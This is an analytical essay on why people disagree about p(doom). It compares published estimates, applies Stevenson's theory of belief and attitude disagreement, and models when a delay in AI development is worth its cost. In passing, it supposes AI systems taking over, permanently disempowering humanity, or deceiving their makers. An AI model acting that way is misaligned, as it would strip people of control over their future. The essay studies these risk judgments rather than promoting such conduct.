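# Do p(doom) disputes turn on beliefs about AI risk or on preferences about action?

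## What a p(doom) figure states, and what the dispute might be about

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Suppose one person says 20% and wants governments to halt the development of more capable systems, while another says 0.1% and wants development to go on as fast as it can. They disagree about what to do, but it is harder to say what else they disagree about. They may expect different futures, or they may expect much the same future but one of them minds the risk more. They may also have had different events in mind when they answered, or each may have given the sort of number that people on their side give.

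L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term "p(doom)" to a programmer who used it in 2009. For years it circulated mainly among AI researchers and on internet forums. It reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported both statements.

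### A degree of belief

A figure like Hubinger's is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certain the event will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). There are no past cases from which to calculate it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, gives 10% to 20% and calls it a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for avoiding vague forecasts, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but points out that waiting does not work well when the event would kill everyone. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), "10%" inside an AI laboratory may mean little more than great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

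Even if their p(doom) figures are guesses, two people have a credal disagreement when they assign different probabilities to the same event, defined in the same way. Public exchanges of p(doom) figures often don't meet this condition.

### Which event, and by when

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it hits about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. Existential risks include extinction, permanent loss of control to AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) counts only extinction. In an interview reported in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton explained his 10% to 20% as the chance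 that AI systems "take over", which people might survive.

How much this matters is visible in the figures that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published in 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out:

- 11% that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a further 9% that most die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, as a result of building AI or soon afterwards. That makes 20% for most people dying.
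- 22% for an AI takeover, whether or not most people die in it.
- 46% that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

Asked for his p(doom), Christiano could have answered 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without changing his mind about anything.

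The period a p(doom) figure covers varies as much as the event. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, found people using the term for death within five to ten years, for death within 80 to 200 years, and for death shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people in every area). Each version has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay remarked that someone who thinks today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align, could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

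Reports of a figure also sometimes change the period it covers. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade", which leaves about four years. L'Express kept the ten years but dropped the "more than" and attributed the figure to Coxon.

People who define doom differently can give very different p(doom) figures even when their forecasts are similar. A comment under King's essay gives an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, and by doom she means that humanity loses control of its future. Bob, who takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone, says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob is an optimist. But Bob thinks loss of control is 95% likely, slightly more than Alice does, and accepts that. Comparing their figures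 hides their serious disagreement, which is about what is tolerable and hardly at all about forecasts.

A shared p(doom) can also be mistaken for agreement. *Taboo P(doom)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes two hypothetical people with the same p(doom). One fears that AI will kill everyone, while the other fears a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and many live well. They would plausibly want different safeguards.

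### The policies behind the number

Suppose the event and the year are fixed. A p(doom) still mixes two judgements, one about how dangerous AI would be under a given policy and one about which policy the world will follow. Anyone who works it through needs a figure for the risk if development continues as now and another for the risk if companies or governments slow it. The all-things-considered figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each course is:

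p(doom) = P(no slowdown) × P(catastrophe if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(catastrophe if slowdown)

Suppose two people both think the risk is 40% if AI development continues and 5% if it slows. One thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, so her p(doom) is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5%, or 36.5%. The other thinks the chance is 80% and gets 12%. The first figure is about three times the second, but the two people agree about AI and, if they care about the same things, about the merits of slowing it. They disagree only about the politics of whether a slowdown will happen. People can also report the same figure while holding different beliefs about AI. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 20% whatever anyone does, and another thinks it is 30% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening. Both will report 20%, but only the second has a reason to campaign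 for a slowdown.

People seldom say which of these figures they are giving. Christiano did in September 2026: he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, *if* someone builds it without more robust alignment. That statement doesn't estimate whether anyone will. Hubinger's "more than 10%" does, at least implicitly, because it depends on how soon he thinks superintelligence will arrive. In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he called the risk from current models low and said that superintelligence was what worried him. A 2026 post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet objects to the bare term because it encourages people to think that AI as such carries one particular chance of doom. One commenter there guessed that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk.

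### Where the estimates stood in autumn 2026

The highest recent figures come from people who expect superintelligence soon and see no way to control it. One of them is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. His estimate appears in Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. Very low figures come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make forecasts on questions with defined losses and dates.

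| Who | Figure | Event and period | Stated or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)", no period given | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Nate Soares | more than 50% | humanity does not have another decade | October 2026 | Business Today |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
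| Elon Musk | about 20% | "p(doom)", no period given | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "p(doom)"; in the earlier interview, AI taking over | August 2026 | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 | CBS News |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2030; by 2050 | October 2026 | Harford |
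| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | reported September 2026 | Scribner |

These figures come from prominent people, not a representative sample, and several are second-hand. Even so, it seems unlikely that definitions explain the whole spread. Christiano gives his most broadly defined event about four times the probability of his most narrowly defined one, while the two people at the start of this section differ by a factor of 200, from 0.1% to 20%.

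### Three readings of the dispute

Many participants think the dispute is mainly about what will happen (the belief reading). In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's theses one at a time: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that control suffices without alignment. Whether these theses are true does not depend on what anyone wants. But Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a description, a prediction and a prescription, so the exchange is not only about forecasting.

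Some survey evidence supports the belief reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, only about a tenth of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents also rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. This difference could arise because beliefs shaped preferences or because people believed whatever suited their preferences.

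If the belief reading is right, the 20% speaker and the 0.1% speaker should recommend roughly the same policy once they agree on how likely the same event is under each policy. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants to find out what drives such differences.

On the preference reading, the dispute is mainly about how much risk is acceptable and what people want done. The author of *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough to seek a pause, and thinks that differences above that level rarely bear on action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, on the same forum, sets the bar for urgent precaution at a 1% chance that within a decade someone develops a technology humanity might not survive. Gowers considers a cut of 0.1 percentage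 points in the risk plainly worth having, because in expectation it saves more than eight million lives. And Coxon and Hubinger share the fear, yet one resigned and the other stayed. (They may also differ in belief, for instance about whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly: Coxon says it is not, while Hubinger believes it is trying its best.)

If this reading is right, the two speakers could agree on every factual question and still recommend opposite policies, and a person whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% would still ask for the same pause. But a threshold for action of 1% or 5%, as in those two posts, falls between the speakers' estimates of 0.1% and 20%. By that standard, their difference in belief affects which policy each should support, so the preference reading fits disputes between people at 10% and 50% much better than it fits theirs.

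On the loyalty reading, a p(doom) figure largely signals which group a person belongs to. King, who is worried about AI himself, calls p(doom) a "shibboleth" of the existential-risk subculture and says that many use a high figure as an ingroup signal, while opponents respond with the label "doomer". Harford says that people also make predictions to start a conversation, get attention and build a reputation. After Hubinger's post, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", with Anthropic and OpenAI both close to going public.

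This view has limits. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that an honest number lets outsiders see how worried the speaker is and leads them to ask why. Soares told his interviewer that he has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade, which would be expensive to do just for show. Coxon claims that senior people at the companies soften their language in the press and sound more frightened in private. If he is right, group pressure leads some people to understate their worry in public, as well as leading others to overstate it.

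If the loyalty reading is right, agreeing on the facts would barely change the numbers people give in public, because people give those numbers to show loyalty rather than to report the facts. The numbers should change when a speaker's audience or allegiance changes, and the gap between people's numbers should shrink when they answer anonymously or stand to lose money for a bad answer.

All three readings can be true in part, even of one person. The woman who says 20% may privately believe 10%, give a higher figure among friends, and want a halt at anything over 1%. The man who says 0.1% may mean extinction by 2030, put the risk for the century at 3%, and think even that risk worth taking for cures and growth. New evidence could bring their credences together without settling their disagreement over policy, or it could raise his estimate enough that he too would want a halt. Which happens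 depends on how his beliefs affect what he wants, a relation that the philosopher C. L. Stevenson worked out for moral arguments in general.

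## Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) was an American philosopher who studied how people argue about right and wrong. He wanted to know whether science could settle such arguments, and he thought the word "disagreement" obscured the answer because it covers two things. "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", written in 1941 and first published in 1948, sets them out most plainly. Stevenson reprinted the essay in *Facts and Values* (1963).

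Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Stevenson uses "attitude" to mean any disposition to be for or against something.

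People can argue about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. In Stevenson's example, two people dispute whether most voters will favour a new tax. They disagree in belief about what voters want, but they may want the same thing themselves. Similarly, two people with the same p(doom) can dispute what p(doom) most AI researchers would give.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a case from Stevenson's main book, *Ethics and Language* (1944), that closely resembles the dispute over AI. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and doesn't want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and still wants to build the technology is in John's position, except that the risk John takes is mostly to himself.

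### The wage dispute

Stevenson's fullest example is a pay dispute. A union representative argues that a company's workers ought to earn more, and the company's representative replies that they ought not to. One favors higher wages and the other opposes them, so they disagree in attitude. They probably disagree in belief too, perhaps about how much the cost of living has risen, or about how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thinks that moral arguments usually mix the two kinds of disagreement, but that disagreement in attitude has the larger role.

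Attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to the dispute. Suppose the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will call this irrelevant even if it is true, because wages in such different circumstances are unlikely to change what either side wants now. The cost of living is relevant because learning about it might change what they want. This test of relevance is psychological, so even a misleading statistic passes if it is likely to change someone's mind.

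The end of the argument also depends on attitudes. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will stop arguing, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. If they agree on every fact raised so far but still want different wages, neither will feel the dispute has ended. They might then look for further facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration or give up on peaceful means.

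Arguments about AI policy work the same way. Take again the woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and wants a halt, and the man who puts it at 0.1% and wants development to go on as fast as it can. If he comes to favour a halt because he fears mass unemployment, their argument about policy is over, although their estimates still differ by a factor of 200. They might also disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2032 or 2036, but that factual disagreement is irrelevant to their argument about policy if neither date would change what either of them recommends.

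In Stevenson's terms, any dispute over whether to halt AI development is a disagreement in attitude, because one side favours the halt and the other opposes it. This is true even if the two sides have the same values and differ only in their forecasts. Asking whether such a dispute depends on beliefs or on preferences therefore means asking how much of the disagreement in attitude results from disagreement in belief and would disappear if that were resolved.

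### How far agreement on the facts would go

Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), calls attitudes "interests" and uses a small quarrel to show why facts matter to them. A wants to go to the cinema and B wants to go to the symphony. A mentions that Greta Garbo, whom B admires, is in the film. B replies that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each is trying to change what the other wants by offering a fact the other could check. Stevenson concludes that people would often stop wanting different things if they knew exactly what they were choosing and what would follow from it.

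But people who agreed on the facts would not always stop disagreeing. In the same essay, a sympathetic man and a cold one argue about whether a public dole (relief payments to the poor) would be good. Stevenson thinks they might still disagree after learning everything the dole would bring about, simply because one is sympathetic and the other isn't, or because one is poor and unemployed and the other is rich. No rational method could then settle the matter, but the sympathetic man could still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other began to care about them. Stevenson does not look down on this kind of persuasion, since he thinks people's personalities grow through such contact with others.

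Evidence can settle a moral dispute only to the extent that the disagreement in attitude rests on disagreement in belief. Stevenson regarded that extent as an open question of psychology. Two people could logically share all their beliefs, make no errors, and still want different things because of their temperament, early training or social status. He thought it useful to assume that shared beliefs will bring shared attitudes, because the assumption keeps people looking for the facts they disagree about, but he saw no good reason to think it true. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because *Ethics and Language* had concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

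Later research has left the question open. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for, and treats how much radical disagreement exists as essentially an empirical question. Many moral disputes are probably not radical. People often disagree about the death penalty, for instance, because they have different beliefs about its effects. A much-discussed candidate for radical disagreement comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that certain kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They explained this by a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues argue that ignorance of the facts does not plausibly explain this moral difference.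 They admit that their case is tentative, because a critic can reply that the people concerned had not reflected enough on their views.

The same reply applies to disputes about AI. Two experts may still disagree after months of discussion because they want different things or because they haven't yet found the fact they disagree about, and their failure to agree doesn't show which.

Self-interest is a further complication. When the rich man in Stevenson's example opposes the dole, his interest in his own money is part of what he wants, and facts may not change it. Tersman mentions philosophers, among them Thomas Nagel, who suggest instead that self-interest distorts moral thinking and makes people resist views they would otherwise find plausible. An AI executive who owns valuable shares and opposes a halt could fit either description. She has a different attitude if Stevenson's is right,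 but if Nagel's is, she may be failing to see something and might change her mind under better conditions for thinking about it.

### What "doom is likely" expresses

Stevenson wrote about words like "good" and "wrong". To extend his account to p(doom) disputes, where people use words like "chance" and "likely", we have to decide whether a difference over a probability is a disagreement in belief or in attitude.

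Stevenson rejected the theory, which he attributed to Thomas Hobbes, that "this is good" means "I desire this". On that theory, someone who replies "no, it isn't good" is only saying that she doesn't desire it, and both speakers can be right. A similar problem arises if "there is a 20% chance of doom" means "my credence in doom is 0.2". Someone who answers "no, the chance is 0.1%" would only be reporting his own credence, and both reports could be true. Yet the speakers plainly think they disagree about AI, and neither doubts that the other has reported their own credence correctly.

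Expressivists about probability, such as the philosopher Seth Yalcin, avoid this result. They hold that "doom is likely" expresses the speaker's credence without describing the speaker's mind or a fact in the world. The two speakers disagree because their credences conflict, even if there is no fact about the chance of doom for either to describe correctly. Some other philosophers think that a probability claim does describe something, such as how strongly the evidence supports the event. Which theory is right matters little for the dispute over AI, because on both, people should settle differences over the probability by looking at evidence.

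Stevenson sorted disagreements by what they are about. In *Ethics and Language*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, disagreement in belief concerns how to describe and explain matters truthfully, while disagreement in attitude concerns what to favour and how to shape things by human effort. A credence is a state of mind, as approval is, but it belongs with belief because new evidence should change it whatever the person hopes for. It also isn't a disposition for or against anything, since a person can have a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe and feel terrified, resigned or willing to take the chance.

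Stevenson also thought that goodness has a "magnetism", meaning that anyone who recognises something as good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour. Judging that a catastrophe is likely, by contrast, changes what a person does only in combination with what she wants.

Stevenson's definition of disagreement in belief needs to be amended to cover differences in credence. It requires two people to hold incompatible beliefs, but at 20% and 0.1%, both speakers think that humanity will probably survive, and neither believes that the catastrophe will happen. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, give a similar case, in which one person has a credence of 0.3 in climate change and another has 0.5. Someone who thinks that all disagreement is between beliefs could reply that these two have opposed beliefs about which credence is appropriate. That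 may be true of forecasters, but many people are more or less confident of things without any opinion about how confident one ought to be. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley also discuss Alex Worsnip's proposal that two people disagree when a single person could not coherently have both of their attitudes. Nobody can coherently give the same event a probability of both 20% and 0.1%, so a difference in credence counts as disagreement under this proposal.

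A speaker may convey more with a sentence than its meaning expresses. In one of Stevenson's examples, a man tells a visiting neighbour that he is loaded down with work. He may want to let the neighbour know how life is going, hint that the neighbour should leave, or get some sympathy. The sentence means the same each time, so the neighbour has to judge the man's purpose from his tone of voice and the circumstances. Similarly, "There is a 20% chance of doom" expresses a credence, but a speaker may also use it to show that she is frightened, signal that she supports a halt, or let the people in the room know whose side she is on. If she gives the same answer on an anonymous questionnaire, it may convey only the credence.

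The word "doom" makes the speaker's purpose harder to judge. Stevenson notes that "old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same person but differ in emotive meaning, the feeling that a word tends to arouse because of how people have used it. A man who calls a woman an old maid will offend her even if he means no harm. "Doom" is similarly more emotive than "human extinction", and it is also vaguer. A forecaster who only wants to report an estimate can therefore sound like a campaigner, and a sceptic who refuses to give a p(doom) may be objecting to the word.

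Someone who gives a p(doom) figure to show loyalty may still believe it. If she does not quite believe it and gives it to show loyalty or feeling, her answer is expressive responding. Expressive responding has little to do with expressivism, a theory of what probability claims mean when people make them sincerely.

### Which way the dependence runs

Stevenson says that facts can help settle moral disputes because beliefs influence attitudes. A child stops wanting to touch a hot coal once he believes it will burn him. Similarly, someone who wants to halt AI development because she thinks a catastrophe is likely may stop wanting to if the evidence persuades her that the risk is tiny.

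Attitudes can also influence beliefs. Someone who has built a career on AI, or who hopes it will cure their illness, may estimate the risk as low because they want it to be low, while someone who already dislikes AI companies may estimate it as high. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* notes that Stevenson recognised influence in both directions, and gives the example of drinkers who form convenient beliefs about a pub's closing time because they want one more beer.

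An attitude can change what a person believes, or only what she says. The drinkers believe that the pub is still open, and they will soon find out that it isn't. A woman who tells her friends 50% but would bet as if the figure were 5% has no such false belief, and further evidence about AI may not change what she tells them.

A survey would show the same pattern whether people's beliefs shape their wishes or their wishes shape their beliefs. One example is the link Field found between wanting AGI soon and trusting the off switch. To tell which is happening, one has to change the belief or the wish and see whether the other changes too. Stevenson illustrates the general point with a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker wonders whether the expert thinks the opening is strong or is being kind. The expert's beliefs about the opening could change while his desire to win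 stayed the same, or the reverse, and either change could alter his move. With AI, an experimenter could give people new evidence about the risk and see whether they change the policy they support, or give them a new reason to want a policy and see whether they change their risk estimate.

Ordinary argument gives weaker clues. If a woman's support for a halt rests on her belief that AI systems will deceive their makers, it should weaken when she gives up that belief. If she immediately replaces each reason she loses and her support never weakens, she may have chosen the policy first and then looked for reasons. But she may also have had several good reasons from the start, in which case losing one should not have changed her mind.

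### When a difference is a disagreement

Some philosophers object that Stevenson's account counts mere differences in attitude as disagreements. If one person prefers vanilla ice cream and another prefers chocolate, they have nothing to disagree about, and perhaps tolerance for risk is a similar matter of taste. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, make a related point with two badminton players. Their desires to win cannot both be satisfied, but it would be odd to say that they disagree. If anything, they agree that winning is worth aiming at. Similarly, two AI companies racing to build superintelligence first need not disagree about whether to build it.

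Stevenson can partly defend his account, because he also requires that at least one side want to change the other's attitude, and neither badminton player does. But Bex-Priestley and Shemmer argue that this condition also excludes real disagreements. If Annie thinks that she ought to smoke and Catherine thinks that Annie ought to quit, they disagree, even if Catherine spitefully hopes that Annie won't change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Stevenson by distinguishing being in disagreement, which is a state, from having a disagreement, which is an activity. Stevenson was probably describing the activity. Two people who have never heard of each other can be in disagreement about AI, and many people whose p(doom) figures newspapers print side by side have never argued with each other. The distinction accounts for Annie and Catherine, but it doesn't explain why the badminton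 players are not in a state of disagreement.

Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, proposes explaining disagreement in attitude in terms of people's plans. For him, to think that one ought to do something is to plan to do it in given circumstances, including circumstances that only other people will ever face. Two people disagree if they have incompatible plans for the same circumstances. The badminton players don't disagree, because each also plans to win if in the other's place. Gibbard admits that even a difference in plans could be a mere difference between people, like having different hair colours. He replies that people do much of their thinking about how to live with each other's help, somewhat as chess players share strategies, and so have reason to treat a different plan as a challenge to their own. He accepts that there may be no point in speaking of disagreement at all when they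 reach an impasse and no longer see any point in consulting each other.

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find this implication of Gibbard's view too hard to accept. An opponent and a defender of abortion seem to disagree however closed their minds are, and perhaps more deeply the more closed they become. Gibbard's view is equally odd when applied to AI. It implies that a campaigner for halting AI development and a campaigner against it would no longer disagree once each had stopped listening to the other, even while both were lobbying the same government.

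On Michael Ridge's account, two people disagree about what someone should do if she could not fully follow both people's advice, provided that they advised her honestly, candidly and without hypocrisy. But people sometimes have good reason not to advise what they think is right. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer imagine a utilitarian who thinks that a certain killing would be right but that advising it would do harm. Similarly, someone may think a halt to AI development is right but advise a government to pass a milder law, because she expects a call for a halt to backfire. She might then give the same advice as someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake. Ridge could require each adviser to recommend exactly what she would do herself, but his account would then be hard to distinguish from Gibbard's and would face the same objection.

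Bex-Priestley and Shemmer's own answer is that two people disagree if and only if three conditions hold:

- They have different attitudes.
- They share a project that sets standards for forming and keeping attitudes.
- Given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has reason to change.

In their later paper, Shemmer and Bex-Priestley apply this to Andy, who plans to paint a fence red, and Bianca, who plans to paint it green. They disagree if they are painting it together, because one of them will have to change plans, but not if they are competing to cover more of the fence in their own colour.

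They also tested whether ordinary speakers call something a disagreement only when beliefs differ. They told 200 people a story about two friends, Buba and Kiki, who have decided to spend the evening together. The friends think a film and a restaurant would be equally good, but each has arbitrarily picked a different one and refuses to do anything else. Excluding those who misunderstood the story, 80% said that Buba and Kiki disagree. This is only one story, and an unusual one, but it suggests that Stevenson's use of "disagreement" for a clash of attitudes fits ordinary speech.

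Neither paper applies the three conditions to credences, and the conditions fit credences a little less neatly than beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, one of them must be false, and whoever holds it has reason to change. A catastrophe will either happen or not, so neither 20% nor 0.1% can turn out exactly right, but 20% will be closer if it happens and 0.1% will be closer if it doesn't. So if both speakers are trying to get at the truth, the gap between them implies that one has reason to move towards the other, although nobody yet knows which. This holds only if they mean the same event. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley describe two people who argue about whether Tommy is a lovely boy without realising they mean different Tommys, and who therefore don't disagree.

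Whether different attitudes to risk amount to a disagreement depends largely on whether each person can act on their own attitude separately. Two adults with different appetites for mountaineering merely differ, since one can climb while the other stays at home. People with different appetites for AI risk don't have that option, because a government will either halt development or let it continue, and a catastrophe would kill them all. As long as they are trying to agree on a policy for everyone, their difference gives at least one of them a reason to reconsider. An executive who has no interest in agreeing on such a policy, and only wants her company to develop the technology first, is closer to the badminton player.

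## How one probability can support opposite decisions

People can agree about the dangers of AI and still want opposite things, like John and his mother in Stevenson's football case. Simple algebra shows when this happens. Suppose a government could delay the most capable AI systems by a few years. The delay would cause harm C, including later cures and slower growth, and a catastrophe would cause loss L. A person can measure C and L in any common unit that captures what she cares about.

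Suppose she thinks the probability of catastrophe is p₀ without the delay and p₁ with it. Her expected loss is p₀ × L if development proceeds and p₁ × L + C if the government delays it. The delay is better if the second amount is smaller:

p₁ × L + C < p₀ × L

This rearranges to:

p₀ − p₁ > C / L

The left side is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe. The right side is her action threshold, the smallest reduction for which she would accept the delay. If she thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the delay, her threshold is 1/100, or one percentage point.

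P(doom) matters here mainly because it limits how much risk a delay can remove. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will oppose the delay unless they think a catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times as bad as the delay. A high p(doom) doesn't settle the matter in the same way, because the delay might remove most of the risk or none of it. Some forum posts set thresholds of 1% or 5% risk for urgent action, but these work only for a policy that would remove nearly all of the risk.

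Some people don't weigh the risk of extinction against benefits, because they think it is wrong to impose that risk on others without their consent. Others would welcome a delay anyway, perhaps because it protects jobs, so they see no downside to weigh and can support it whatever they think about catastrophe.

### Six people and one delay

The six people below are imaginary. They are all considering the same delay and mean the same event by "catastrophe".

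| Person | Cut in risk expected from the delay (percentage points) | Action threshold (percentage points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | delay |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | proceed |
| Carla | 5 | 10 | proceed |
| Dan | 0.5 | 0.1 | delay |
| Eve | 0 | anything above 0 | proceed |
| Fay | 0.5 | 10 | proceed |

Suppose Ann and Carla both have a p(doom) of 20% and think the delay would lower it to 15%. Ann thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the delay, while Carla, who may be ill and hoping for a cure, thinks it would be only 10 times as bad. The five-point reduction in risk is therefore enough to make Ann want the delay, but not Carla.

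Eve puts the chance of doom at 90%. She also thinks that nobody would learn to control AI in the extra years, so the risk would still be 90% when they ended. She therefore opposes the delay, as an optimist would. (She might still support a permanent ban, which could remove the whole 90%.)

We can find out which difference a dispute depends on by swapping two people's estimates of the cut while keeping their thresholds fixed, then swapping their thresholds while keeping their estimates fixed. Ann and Ben have the same threshold. Ben would want the delay too if he expected the cut that Ann expects, and Ann would proceed if she expected the cut that Ben expects. Their dispute is entirely about what the delay would achieve. Ann and Carla expect the same cut, so they disagree only because their thresholds differ.

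Carla and Dan differ in both their estimates and their thresholds. Carla expects the delay to cut the risk by 5 points and opposes it, while Dan expects a cut of 0.5 points and wants it. Their thresholds explain the dispute, because exchanging thresholds would reverse both decisions and exchanging estimates would change neither.

People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. Ann and Dan both want the delay, but if a study convinced everyone that the delay would cut the risk by only 0.5 points, Ann would change her mind and Dan wouldn't.

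Fay's dispute with Ann is harder to classify. These are the decisions that follow from each combination of their numbers:

| | Ann's threshold (1) | Fay's threshold (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's estimate (5) | delay | proceed |
| Fay's estimate (0.5) | proceed | proceed |

Fay would want the delay only if she adopted both Ann's estimate and Ann's threshold, but Ann would change her decision if she adopted either of Fay's numbers. The dispute therefore has no unique "factual share". If we change Fay's estimate first and then her threshold, the change in her decision seems to be due entirely to the threshold. If we reverse the order, it seems to be due entirely to the estimate. We could average the two orders and call the dispute half factual, but we couldn't use that figure to predict what would happen if Ann and Fay learned more.

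Two people who come to agree on the cut will still disagree about the delay only if the agreed figure lies between their thresholds. Ann and Fay would both proceed if they agreed on 0.5 points and both delay if they agreed on 20, but they would disagree at 5. Ann and Carla already agree on 5 points, so their dispute looks like a pure difference in preference, but evidence that moved them both to 0.5 or to 20 would end it.

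Thresholds also depend partly on beliefs. Carla may have a high threshold because she expects AI to cure most diseases. If she learned that it wouldn't, she would see less harm in the delay and her threshold would fall. So a difference in thresholds may be a factual disagreement about AI's benefits rather than its dangers.

### How much risk economic growth is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society has to choose how many years to run it. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

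Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction from running the AI for another year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. That year also brings 10% growth, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

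How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Jones finds:

- With a risk aversion of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
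- With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.
- With a risk aversion of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. Consumption rises by 27%, and the total risk is 2%.

People who agree that the risk is 1% a year could therefore accept very different total risks. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the loss from another year is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so people with any of these three levels of risk aversion should shut the AI down immediately. Two people with a risk aversion of 1 would therefore disagree about whether to keep the AI running if one believed the yearly risk was 1% and the other believed it was 2%.

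In a second model, society decides once whether to build the AI or do without it, and any catastrophe happens immediately. If V is the value of a future with safe AI and W is the value of a future without AI, society loses V in a catastrophe and V − W by giving up AI. The action threshold is therefore (V − W) / V, which is Jones's formula for the largest acceptable risk. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

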